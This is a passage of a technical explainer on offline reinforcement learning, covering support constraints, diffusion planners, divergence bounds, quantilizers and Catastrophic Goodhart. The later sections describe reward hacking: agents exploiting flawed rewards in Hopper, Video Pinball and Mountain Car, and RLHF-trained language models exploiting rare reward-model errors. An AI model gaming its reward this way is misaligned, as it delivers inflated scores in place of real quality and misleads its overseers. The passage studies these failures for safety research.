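A hallway has only one recorded action, so ρ equals β and the formula gives the ordinary CQL penalty at half strength. In a room, ρ concentrates on the wrong direction. If π still equals β there, CQL leaves the action values unchanged, while ReDS raises the value of the exit action by nearly α/2. The agent trained with ReDS reached the goal 80% of the time.

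ReDS only approximates a support constraint. When the planner always takes the exit action, the formula still lowers that action's value by 9α, compared with 19α under CQL. A more direct approach would estimate β, reweight it toward good actions and keep π close to the result. Singh and colleagues avoided this because errors in the estimate of β would carry over into the policy, and in CQL they could cause severe overestimation.

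### Safety against improvement

To state the problem in general, Singh and colleagues define a measure called *differential concentrability*. Let D(s) be the divergence of π from β in state s, and μ(s) the share of the dataset that comes from that state. The measure is

C = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²],

where s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn independently from those that π visits. It is large when the policy departs from the data much more in some states than in others.

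Suppose a room and a hallway are visited equally often and are equally common in the data. The paper uses the divergence D = Σ π(a|s)[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]. If a policy always takes the exit action, which makes up 5% of the recorded actions in the room, and the only recorded action in the hallway, then D is 19 in the room and 0 in the hallway, which gives C = 19. A policy with D = 9.5 in both has the same average divergence but C = 0.

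Their Theorem 3.1 fixes a safety level ζ, the most by which the learned policy may be worse than the behavior policy. It then bounds how much the learned policy can improve on the behavior policy for any choice of α. Sampling error adds a term to the possible loss, which grows with √C and shrinks as the dataset grows. A larger α offsets this term, so when C is large, the planner needs a large α to stay within ζ. But the upper limit on improvement falls as α rises. The designer can either accept little improvement or choose a smaller α and give up the safety level. The theorem already assumes that the designer knows the best α.

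The proof builds on an earlier performance guarantee for CQL-like methods, so it limits the improvement that can come with *provable* safety. A particular algorithm might do better than its guarantee. Still, the maze suggests that the difficulty is real. According to the paper, the difficulty arises only with more than one state, since with a single state a designer can in principle tune α for that state.

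### How uneven is real data?

Earlier experiments gave little reason to use support constraints. Wu and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of penalty, and distribution constraints did well on the D4RL datasets. Singh and colleagues argue that these benchmarks lack the feature that makes distribution constraints fail, which is behavior that is much more random in some states than in others. Many of the policies that generated the data came from training methods that keep behavior about equally random in every state.

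They checked this on two D4RL datasets in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. With a policy trained by CQL, the standard deviation of D across states was 2 in both. They then recorded new data in similar mazes. The standard deviation was 18 in "noisy" datasets, where the randomness of the behavior varied by region, and 9 in "biased" ones, where the preferred route varied. They did not measure the other D4RL datasets, so the claim about those is based on how people collected the data.

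| New dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS clearly led on the noisy data but not on the biased data. The experiment used only three random seeds, and the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by testing it. BEAR and EDAC, two older methods that also aim at a support constraint, scored zero on all four datasets. Poor tuning may explain the zeros, since all the methods used settings copied from the corresponding D4RL tasks. But having a support constraint in its theory is evidently not enough for an algorithm to get the benefit.

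Results with a robot arm were similar. In a simple sorting task with fairly even data, CQL succeeded 31.2% of the time and ReDS 31.4%. In a harder version with much more uneven data, the rates were 6.1% for CQL and 23.1% for ReDS. When the arm had to pick up an object and place it on a tray, the recorded behavior succeeded 4% of the time, CQL 6.5% and ReDS 15.1%. On six ordinary D4RL movement datasets, ReDS totaled 550 points and CQL 524, a small difference that fits the explanation.

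### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Staying within the data can have a surprisingly large effect, even apart from the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) altered the rewards in standard datasets by setting them all to zero, drawing each at random between 0 and 1, or reversing their signs. They trained five existing algorithms on the altered data and evaluated the resulting policies with the true reward. The algorithms were CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past trajectories and a target return. ATAC and PSPI judge a policy by a pessimistic value function chosen from those that roughly fit the recorded steps.

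The table shows some of ATAC's scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data records what an agent did during training.

| Dataset | Recorded behavior | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
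| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one, and about twice as well as the recorded behavior. Plain imitation scored 53.3, so copying does not explain the result. The agents also fell less often. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. ATAC's lasted 808 steps with the true reward and at least 997 with each wrong one, even though none of the wrong rewards was designed to keep the agent upright.

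Li and colleagues found similar effects in tasks where a robot arm has to reach a goal. They used 15 tasks from the Meta-World collection, with 10 scripted demonstrations and 100 noisy ones for each. On the peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones. Imitation did better on other tasks, such as picking an object out of a bin, where it succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC never got above about 50% with any reward.

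The results also differed by algorithm. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zero reward. A control experiment suggests that this drop came from deleted data rather than from the wrong reward. Before training on wrong rewards in Hopper and Walker2d, the researchers had deleted the steps in which the robot falls. When they deleted the same steps but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. ATAC and PSPI were much less sensitive to the deletion.

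Another reservation about the good scores is that the researchers used the true reward to tune the degree of pessimism. For each dataset and type of reward, they chose from up to four settings according to the true score in trial runs. The training itself never used the true reward, but someone with no usable reward at all could not choose a setting this way.

### Staying inside the data for good

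Li and colleagues explain the effect by showing that a pessimistic planner implicitly solves a constrained problem. Let c(s,a) be 1 if the pair (s,a) is outside the support of the data and 0 otherwise. The planner in effect maximizes the return under whatever rewards the dataset contains, subject to

E[Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all future steps. It must expect never to leave the data. The paper proves that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, come close to solving this problem. The proof uses an imagined adversary again, but a different one from the opponent behind the KL penalty. This adversary must leave the rewards of recorded actions alone and may make everything outside the data as bad as it likes, down to some floor. A planner that does well against all such changes cannot afford to leave the data often.

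This is a stronger requirement than the rule at the start of this section, which looks only at the current action. Suppose a recording stops whenever the robot leans too far. The last step before the stop is in the data, so a planner that checks one action at a time may take it and find itself in a state with no recorded continuation. A planner that satisfies the long-term constraint avoids the lean in the first place. (This is why the researchers deleted the falls. If the dataset contains them as ordinary endings, a planner can stay inside the data by falling over.)

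With zero reward, all policies that stay within the data score equally and any that leave it score lower, so the planner learns to stay. Negated rewards are a harder test, because each further step adds a penalty and a fall would end the penalties. ATAC and PSPI let value estimates fall as low as twice the discounted value of receiving the worst reward forever. If the worst reward is −3 and γ = 0.99, the value of hopping forever is no lower than −300, while the estimated value of leaving the data can fall to −600, so the planner keeps hopping.

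Restricting choice to actions in the data leads to good behavior only if the data favors good behavior. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. A dataset has it for a given class of wrong rewards if, for each reward in the class, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also comes close to the best possible return under the true reward. The proof also assumes that the data covers the states and actions the best policy would visit.

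One source of such a bias is expert data, where the only way to stay inside the data is to act like the expert. Another is a recording that ends when something goes wrong. In Hopper, an episode stops when the robot falls, so the long trajectories are the good ones. The goal-reaching tasks had a similar bias because the researchers marked success as a permanent end state and cut off failures after 500 steps. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, and training there with wrong rewards achieved little more than imitation. One HalfCheetah dataset mixed a mediocre policy with an expert, so both kinds of running were inside the data and only the reward could distinguish them. With wrong rewards, ATAC's scores on it fell to between 41 and 46, well below the average of the recorded behavior.

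For the same reason, wider coverage can weaken the protection. The replay data for Hopper is more varied than the medium data, so there are more ways to stay within it. ATAC scores higher on the replay data than on the medium data when trained with the true reward (101.5 versus 84.8), but much lower when trained with the negated reward (48.1 versus 91.5). Researchers usually want offline data to be as exploratory as possible, but Li and colleagues point out that this is a poor choice when the reward is unreliable.

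The effect also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A high score on Hopper does not show that an algorithm uses rewards well, since ATAC can score high without any rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control.

They also tested whether the constraint could make a policy safe without a specialized safety algorithm. They took 16 datasets in which simulated vehicles should avoid hazards, removed every step that incurred a safety cost, and trained ATAC on the rest. The resulting policy stayed within the cost limit in 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialized method for each task, which also learned from the unsafe data, did so in 7. In the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Deleting the unsafe steps helps only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data and the algorithm finds it.

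A planner restricted to actions in the data also keeps any faults found throughout the data. Li and colleagues warn that if the people who produced the records treated one group worse than another, new reward labels will not easily correct this, because the fairer decisions may not appear in the data.

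## Planning by sampling from a model of recorded trajectories

The penalties and bans described so far mostly judge a plan one action at a time. A planner can instead learn what whole recorded trajectories look like, generate new ones of the same kind, and act on one with a high estimated return. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser, an influential system of this type, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. They wanted to avoid plans that exploit a world model's errors, and compared such plans to adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a network). Diffuser uses one generative model both to predict what will happen and to propose actions.

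### How Diffuser makes a plan

Diffuser represents a trajectory as an array with one column per time step. Each column contains a state and an action. In Hopper, these are 11 + 3 = 14 numbers, so a 32-step plan is an array of 448 numbers.

For training, the program takes a recorded array, mixes it with a random amount of noise, and has a network predict the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. The trained network can then turn noise into a plausible trajectory, much as a diffusion policy turns noise into an action. A second network learns to predict the return of a trajectory from its noisy version. To act, the program goes through these steps:

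1. It observes the current state and fills an array with random noise.
2. The first network computes a slightly less noisy array.
3. The program shifts this array in the direction that raises the second network's predicted return.
4. It overwrites the first state in the array with the actual current state.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. It executes the first action, discards the rest of the plan, and starts again from the new state.

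If the task is to reach a particular place, the program can fix the last state in the array as well, instead of using the return. The network then fills in the columns between, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. Diffuser generates all time steps together, rather than in order, because the right first action depends on where the plan is going.

Janner and colleagues tested this in Maze2D, where the data comes from a controller traveling between random locations. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, Diffuser averaged 119.5 across three mazes and IQL averaged 47.0. When the goal changed in every episode, the same trained Diffuser model averaged 129.4 and an adapted version of IQL averaged 16.9. On the D4RL movement tasks, where planning far ahead matters less, Diffuser scored about the same as CQL (77.5 and 77.6).

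When Diffuser's network was used as an ordinary world model inside a conventional search routine, it did no better than acting at random on the movement tasks. Its predictions were therefore not accurate enough for search, and Diffuser's success came from sampling plans from the model.

### The KL solution for whole plans

Diffuser aims to sample a trajectory τ with a probability proportional to

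p(τ) · exp(R(τ)),

where p is the learned distribution of recorded trajectories and R is the sum of rewards. This is the solution β exp(Q/α) of the KL-penalized problem, with whole trajectories in place of single actions. If a planner may choose any distribution q over trajectories and maximizes

E[R(τ)] − α KL(q||p),

the same proof as before gives q(τ) = p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α)/Z. Diffuser's formula is the case α = 1. Multiplying the shift in step 3 by a guidance strength w corresponds to α = 1/w, so stronger guidance means a weaker penalty. (The samples only approximate the formula, because exact sampling is intractable.)

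When outcomes are random, applying the formula to trajectories instead of actions also favors good luck, because a trajectory includes the results of its actions. Suppose the data contains two actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 5. The second gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. At α = 1, the weights are 0.5 · e⁵ ≈ 74 for the first action's trajectory, 0.05 · e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101 for the second action's lucky trajectory and 0.45 for its unlucky one. The planner therefore chooses the second action 94% of the time and gets an average reward of about 1.25. With a KL penalty applied to the actions' average values, it would choose the first action 98% of the time.

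An and Zhou (2026) also observe in *DPDP* that a high-return sample shows only one possible continuation. This problem does not arise if each action has only one possible result, as Janner and colleagues assume.

### Three ways to raise the return

Shifting the array toward a higher predicted return is called gradient guidance. In a second method, the network receives each trajectory's return as an extra input during training and is given a high return as that input when planning. The program computes the noise prediction with and without the requested return and amplifies the difference between the two predictions by a factor of w. In effect, this multiplies a plan's probability by the w-th power of the probability that the plan achieves the requested return.

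In the third method, the program samples n plans from the unchanged model, scores them with a value network, and follows the highest-scoring one. This can make a plan at most n times as likely as it was under the model, whereas weighting plans by exp(R/α) has no such limit.

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, a study of more than 6,000 trained models. They used D4RL's two groups of maze tasks and its Kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm has to do several things in a row, such as opening a cabinet. The table shows each method's average score on each group of tasks, using the planning stride (the number of time steps between the states in a plan) that worked best for that method on that group.

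| Tasks | No guidance | Gradient guidance | Requested return | Best of many plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |

Most earlier planners had used one of the first two methods, but simple selection worked best in both kinds of maze. In AntMaze, requesting a high return did worse than no guidance, although the researchers had tuned both w and the requested return for each task. One likely reason is that the return still available changes as the task proceeds. Once a robot has finished three of four jobs, no plan from that point can earn the full return. Lu and colleagues also found that always requesting a normalized return of 1 could produce unrealistic or unstable plans.

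They explain the exception in Kitchen by arguing that selection works well if the data contains many nearly optimal trajectories, because some samples will then be good. Most of the Kitchen data is far from optimal. This explanation fits all three groups, but three groups are too few to test it well.

Lu and colleagues combined the best choices into a planner called Diffusion Veteran. It plans only the states, often many time steps apart, and a separate *inverse dynamics* model infers the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one. With a stride of 1, meaning that every time step is planned, planning states and actions together scored 52.3 on Kitchen and planning them separately scored 77.5. Larger strides also helped, though unevenly. In AntMaze, Diffusion Veteran scored 57.8 at a stride of 1, 29.6 at 5 and 83.2 at 25, while the original Diffuser scored 13.3. On the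 movement tasks, however, Diffusion Veteran scored 83.5, less than the 87.9 of a leading diffusion policy that picks one action at a time.

### Plans that go through walls

Strong guidance can push a plan far outside the data. Suppose one number in the plan follows a bell curve under the model, and the predicted return R rises by 1 for each standard deviation. Guidance of strength w multiplies the curve by exp(wR), which moves its center by w standard deviations and gives a divergence of w²/2 nats from the original curve. The plan is only slightly unusual at w = 1, but at w = 10, the largest strength that Lu and colleagues tried, the center is ten standard deviations out, where there is no data. The denoising network has learned only from noisy versions of recorded trajectories, so both its corrections and the predicted returns are extrapolations there.

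A learned model also doesn't rule out impossible trajectories. A trajectory through a wall has a true probability of zero, but a network that generates coordinates usually assigns it a small positive probability. Suppose each step in a maze has a reward of −1, and the model gives a shortcut through a wall one millionth of the probability of the way around. If the shortcut saves 14 steps, then at α = 1 its higher reward multiplies its relative weight by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so it is still the more likely plan.

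Selection can fail in the same way, and here there are measurements. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of candidates in their own version of Diffusion Veteran. In the large Maze2D maze, a single sample was often a poor plan. With 500 or 5,000 candidates, the planner tended to pick trajectories unlike the data, with inflated value estimates. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, repeated the test with 500 candidates, and some of the selected plans crossed walls or left the maze altogether. (The first author here is Yuan Lu; the 2025 study was by Haofei Lu.)

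As with BCQ's candidate actions, a larger sample is more likely to include a rare plan whose value is overestimated, and the planner will then choose that plan. Ki and colleagues' average scores show how much this affects performance.

| Candidates | Movement tasks | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 141.9 |
| 50 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 158.5 |
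| 500 | 83.8 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 164.2 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 500 lowered the score by about 8 points in Kitchen and 5 in AntMaze. The score rose in Maze2D, even though this is where the researchers had seen the impossible plans. Those plans probably do little harm there because the agent follows only the beginning of each plan before making a new one, and a plan that later crosses a wall can still start in the right direction. An impossible plan does more harm if the agent carries it out without replanning, or if the fault is in the first few steps.

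One remedy is to choose among the candidates at random, with weights proportional to exp(R/α), instead of always taking the best. Ki and colleagues note that an earlier method does this with single actions. Random selection restores the KL penalty and reduces the preference for inflated estimates, but it brings back the problem of choosing α.

### Three repairs

Ki and colleagues' method, Prior Guidance, avoids generating many candidates. If the denoising adds no further randomness, each array of starting noise leads to one plan. Prior Guidance learns a distribution of starting noise that leads to good plans, samples from it, and leaves the denoising network unchanged. Training maximizes the plan's estimated value minus α times a divergence between the learned noise distribution and the standard one.

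If every starting array leads to a different plan, this divergence equals the divergence between the two distributions of *plans*, because denoising changes both densities by the same factor. The plan densities themselves are intractable, but both noise distributions are bell curves, so the program can calculate the penalty exactly. (With only 20 denoising steps, as Ki and colleagues concede, the one-to-one match does not quite hold.)

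They use the divergence in the direction KL(reference||learned). For one number in the noise array, with a learned mean μ and width s, it is

ln s + (1 + μ²)/(2s²) − ½.

Moving the mean of the planner's distribution by 2 adds a penalty of 2 nats. Narrowing its width from 1 to 0.1 adds 47 nats, though the penalty would be only 1.8 nats if the KL divergence were taken in the other direction. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the planner from always producing the same plan.

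Yuan Lu and colleagues kept the many candidates and added a test of whether each plan is feasible. Their method, SAGE, trains a network on the recorded data to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. It then measures how much each candidate's planned states differ from these predictions over the first ten steps. SAGE discards the worst fifth of the candidates and subtracts a small multiple of each remaining candidate's error from its value.

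To check that the error detects impossible steps, the researchers shuffled the actions in short stretches of recorded trajectories so that they no longer matched the states. The error rose sharply in those stretches. In comparisons between a shuffled step and an untouched one, the shuffled step had the higher error between 94% and 99% of the time, depending on the task group.

The table shows how much each method changed Diffusion Veteran's average scores. Each group of researchers trained its own copy of Diffusion Veteran, so each method has two comparisons.

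| Method and comparison | Movement tasks | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Guidance, against own copy | +1.6 | +6.5 | +3.5 | +6.1 |
| Prior Guidance, against published scores | +1.1 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| SAGE, against own copy | +1.5 | +3.8 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| SAGE, against published scores | +0.9 | +1.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 |

The two copies of Diffusion Veteran differed by 7 points on Kitchen, more than either Prior Guidance or SAGE gained there. SAGE's gains over its own copy were statistically significant everywhere except in Maze2D, but the test accounts only for variation between episodes, not between training runs. Prior Guidance has a clearer advantage in speed because it generates one plan per decision, while Diffusion Veteran generates 50. SAGE adds about 7% to the time per decision.

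SAGE can also reject new plans that would work. Its error is high for impossible transitions, but it can also be high for possible ones that are absent from the data. When the researchers made the filter too strict, it discarded high-value plans and scores fell.

The third repair, An and Zhou's DPDP, changes how actions are selected to carry out a plan. Several actions may lead to the same planned state, and an inverse dynamics model selects among them according to how often they occur in the data. DPDP multiplies the model's probability for each action by p_Q/p_B, where p_B is a policy that imitates the recorded behavior and p_Q is a policy trained to prefer valuable actions. Suppose a clumsy action and a smooth one reach the planned state equally reliably, and the data contains them in a ratio of 9 to 1. The inverse model then gives the clumsy action a probability of 90%. If p_Q gives the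 smooth action a probability of 80%, so does DPDP. An action that cannot reach the planned state keeps a probability of zero.

This too solves a KL-penalized problem, with the inverse model as the reference policy. An and Zhou report that DPDP achieved higher average returns than the underlying planner on the movement tasks, AntMaze and Maze2D. In both kinds of maze, it also did better than the value-trained policy alone. But DPDP takes the planned state as given, so it can't repair a plan whose next state lies behind a wall.

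### Routes nobody recorded

Diffuser is trained to reproduce recorded trajectories, but it can also generate new ones by joining parts of them, which is called *stitching*. Janner and colleagues trained it on trajectories that only ran in straight lines. When they fixed a suitable start and goal, it produced V-shaped plans that followed one line to an intersection and then another line from there.

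The network can produce a route that no recording contains in full because of how it processes the array. In a single denoising step, each column depends only on its neighbors, so the step can only make nearby states and actions fit together. Over many steps, these local corrections spread along the plan until all of it is consistent. The network also processes every position in the same way, so a plan can start with a piece from the end of a recording.

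A few recorded trips can be recombined into many new routes. Suppose a road has ten stretches joined end to end, each with an upper and a lower lane, and the data contains two trips, one always in the upper lane and one always in the lower. If a traveler can change lanes wherever two stretches meet, pieces of those two trips can be combined into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, of which 1,022 are new.

The formula p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α) gives positive probability only to trajectories that already have it under p. The planner can still produce stitched routes, which join parts of different recorded trajectories, because p is the distribution the network learned, and the network generalizes beyond the recordings. If it reproduced the recorded trajectories perfectly, a stitched route would have probability zero and guidance could not produce it. The same generalization also produces plans that pass through walls.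 To get stitched routes without these plans, a designer needs a network that generalizes about the order of steps but is accurate about each step.

It is not clear how much the local design contributes in practice. The 2025 comparison also replaced Diffuser's type of network, which works on neighboring columns, with a Transformer, which can relate any two time steps directly. At a stride of 15, the Transformer scored 79 in AntMaze against 81 for the local network, and 164 against 155 in Maze2D. In Kitchen, at a stride of 4, it scored 84 against 25. So a planner can do well, even in mazes, without being restricted to local checks. But these scores do not separate stitched routes from routes already in the data, so they can't show which network stitches better.

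Stitching also requires the state to contain everything that affects the next step. Two trajectories may cross at a point on a map while one robot is moving fast and the other slowly. If the state omits speed, the planner can join them into a turn that no robot could make.

Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations of block stacking, then asked it for towers in a specified order or for new arrangements. On a scale where 100 means perfect execution, Diffuser scored 45.6 on the ordered towers and 58.9 on the rearrangements, while BCQ and CQL scored zero on both. The data contained the motions of grasping and placing a block, and the planner had to combine them for a new goal.

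Stitching only combines recorded steps in new orders. If no recorded robot ever jumped over a gap, no combination of recorded steps contains a jump, even if one would be useful. A sampled plan might still include a jump, but only through the same extrapolation that produces shortcuts through walls, and the data would not show whether the jump works.

A plan can be unsafe even when each of its steps is ordinary. Suppose a household robot's data shows it lighting a burner, stepping into the hall while a pot simmers, and, on other days, going from the hall out of the house. If the state describes only what the robot can currently see, the planner can join these recordings at the hall and produce a plan that leaves the house with the burner on. SAGE would not flag this plan, because every transition in it is easy to predict.

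## How much harm each kind of bound still allows

Suppose that a household robot following its reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance each day of leaving the house with a burner on. A planner that obeys a bound can still raise that chance, by an amount that depends on which quantity the bound limits. We can calculate the worst case for each kind of bound.

### One event under five bounds

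Let p be the probability of the harmful event under the reference policy and x its probability under the planner's policy. Many plans may lead to the event, but only their total probability matters here. The smallest change to the reference policy that moves this total from p to x is to multiply the probability of every harmful plan by x/p and that of every harmless plan by (1−x)/(1−p). Each bound then becomes a condition on p and x.

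*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average of π/β − 1 over what π does, and is the measure D that Singh and colleagues used to compare rooms and hallways. A cap on the density ratio keeps π/β below a fixed number everywhere.

| Bound | Condition on x | Highest x if p is one in a million | Highest x if p is one in a billion |
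|---|---|---|---|
| Support constraint | x = 0 if p = 0 | 100% | 100% |
| KL divergence of at most 10 nats | x ln(x/p) + (1−x) ln[(1−x)/(1−p)] ≤ 10 | 76% | 52% |
| Total variation of at most 0.1 | x ≤ p + 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Chi-squared of at most 100 | x ≤ p + √(100p(1−p)) | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Density ratio of at most 100 | x ≤ 100p | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

The support constraint allows the event because its probability is above zero. A threshold of 1% would rule it out if it came from a single rare action, but not if it came from a series of common ones.

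The limits in the table are arbitrary, so the rows alone don't rank the bounds. A fairer comparison starts with the policies whose density ratio is at most 100, which all have a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of at most 99. But limiting only the KL divergence to 4.6 nats allows the event a probability of up to 38%, while limiting only the chi-squared divergence to 99 allows up to about 1%.

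KL is so permissive because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Raising the event's probability from one in a million to 76% multiplies it by about 760,000, but the logarithm of that is only 13.5. Even a KL limit of 0.1 nats lets the event's probability rise to 1.2%. With a limit of 10 nats, the designer can be sure of keeping it below 1% only if p is below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

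### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a planner that respects a density-ratio cap and called it a *quantilizer*. The quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under β. The quantilizer drops all the others and scales up the ones it keeps, so each of them gets a probability of β(a)/q. (If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, that action gets less.) No action ever gets more than β(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does. The expected harm under the quantilizer's policy π is

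Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ β(a)c(a).

Picking from the top 10% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The proof holds for any kind of harm, so the designer does not have to foresee it.

No other rule with this guarantee does better by the planner's own estimates. If a rule gave some action a probability above β(a)/q, a harm that only this action causes would exceed the limit. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability at or below β(a)/q. The best such rule gives the highest-ranked actions this maximum until the probabilities sum to one, as the quantilizer does.

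In the earlier three-action example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the rare third action 1% of the time and the second 99% of the time. It averages 2.08 if the third action is really worth its estimated value of 10, and 1.98 if that action is worth nothing. This is almost the same as choosing the best of ten samples, which has the same guarantee because it also makes no action more than ten times as likely.

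The guarantee requires that ordinary actions do little harm on average, because the quantilizer may multiply that harm. It also assumes that this average does not conceal large harms offset by large benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the condition exactly. Carey splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the planner can see, and a hidden part. If the hidden part averages at least −k over the reference behavior and is never higher than c, then under the quantilizer it averages at least

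−k/q − c(1−q)/q.

Suppose 99% of ordinary actions bring a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 1% do a hidden harm of 109. The average is only −0.1, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take the harmful actions 10% of the time, which would lower its average hidden reward to −10. If ordinary actions had no hidden benefits, an average of −0.1 could fall only to −1. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

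Carey proves that if the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure maximization gives the best guarantee. If the reward has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed explicit rewards. In a version of Hopper, the explicit reward was how far the robot leaned forward, and a program that maximized it leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the true reward penalized this. In Mountain Car, the explicit reward was the car's distance to the right, and the program parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish.

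The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is disappointing because that is the only one of the three games the guarantee covers. However, the theorem assumes exact sampling, while the tested quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best demonstrations. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

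### Rare errors of enormous size

The 76% in the first table is a worst case. Maximizing reward doesn't particularly favor plans that leave a burner on, but it does favor plans whose reward is too high by mistake. This can cause problems in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. A network called a *reward model*, fitted to people's judgments, scores the language model's answers. Training maximizes this score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The score U is a proxy reward, equal to the true quality V plus an error X.

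Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error is *heavy-tailed*. This means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so that

e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ for every a > 0.

If a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below ε.

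The proof constructs such a distribution. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a score above t to c/t, leaving the proportions on each side of the threshold unchanged. Each of these answers scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. The cost in KL is at most about

(c/t) · ln[1/P(U > t)].

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as the threshold rises.

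The next table shows this for c = 10. The reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. The average score rises by about 15 in the first case and 10 in the second, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
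| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

A policy in the bottom row answers like the original model except once in 100,000 times, when it gives an answer with an enormous score. This raises its average score by 15 points, but its average true quality hardly changes if true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

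Limiting chi-squared, shown in the last column, also limits the damage if the error has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference policy, because the average error can then rise by at most σ√χ². This fails for heavier tails. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, its variance is infinite and the same construction drives chi-squared to zero as well. A density-ratio cap of 100 would still work, because it keeps the average of any nonnegative quantity to at most 100 times its average under the reference policy.

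But a cap does not ensure that the planner gains anything. A quantilizer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, a case Kwa and colleagues also analyze. If the error is independent of the true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the selected answers returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises, because the high scores are then almost all due to error.

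The result is much better with light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. This result requires independence. In their counterexample, quality V is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the score is exactly right except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has an error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the very highest scores come from mediocre answers.

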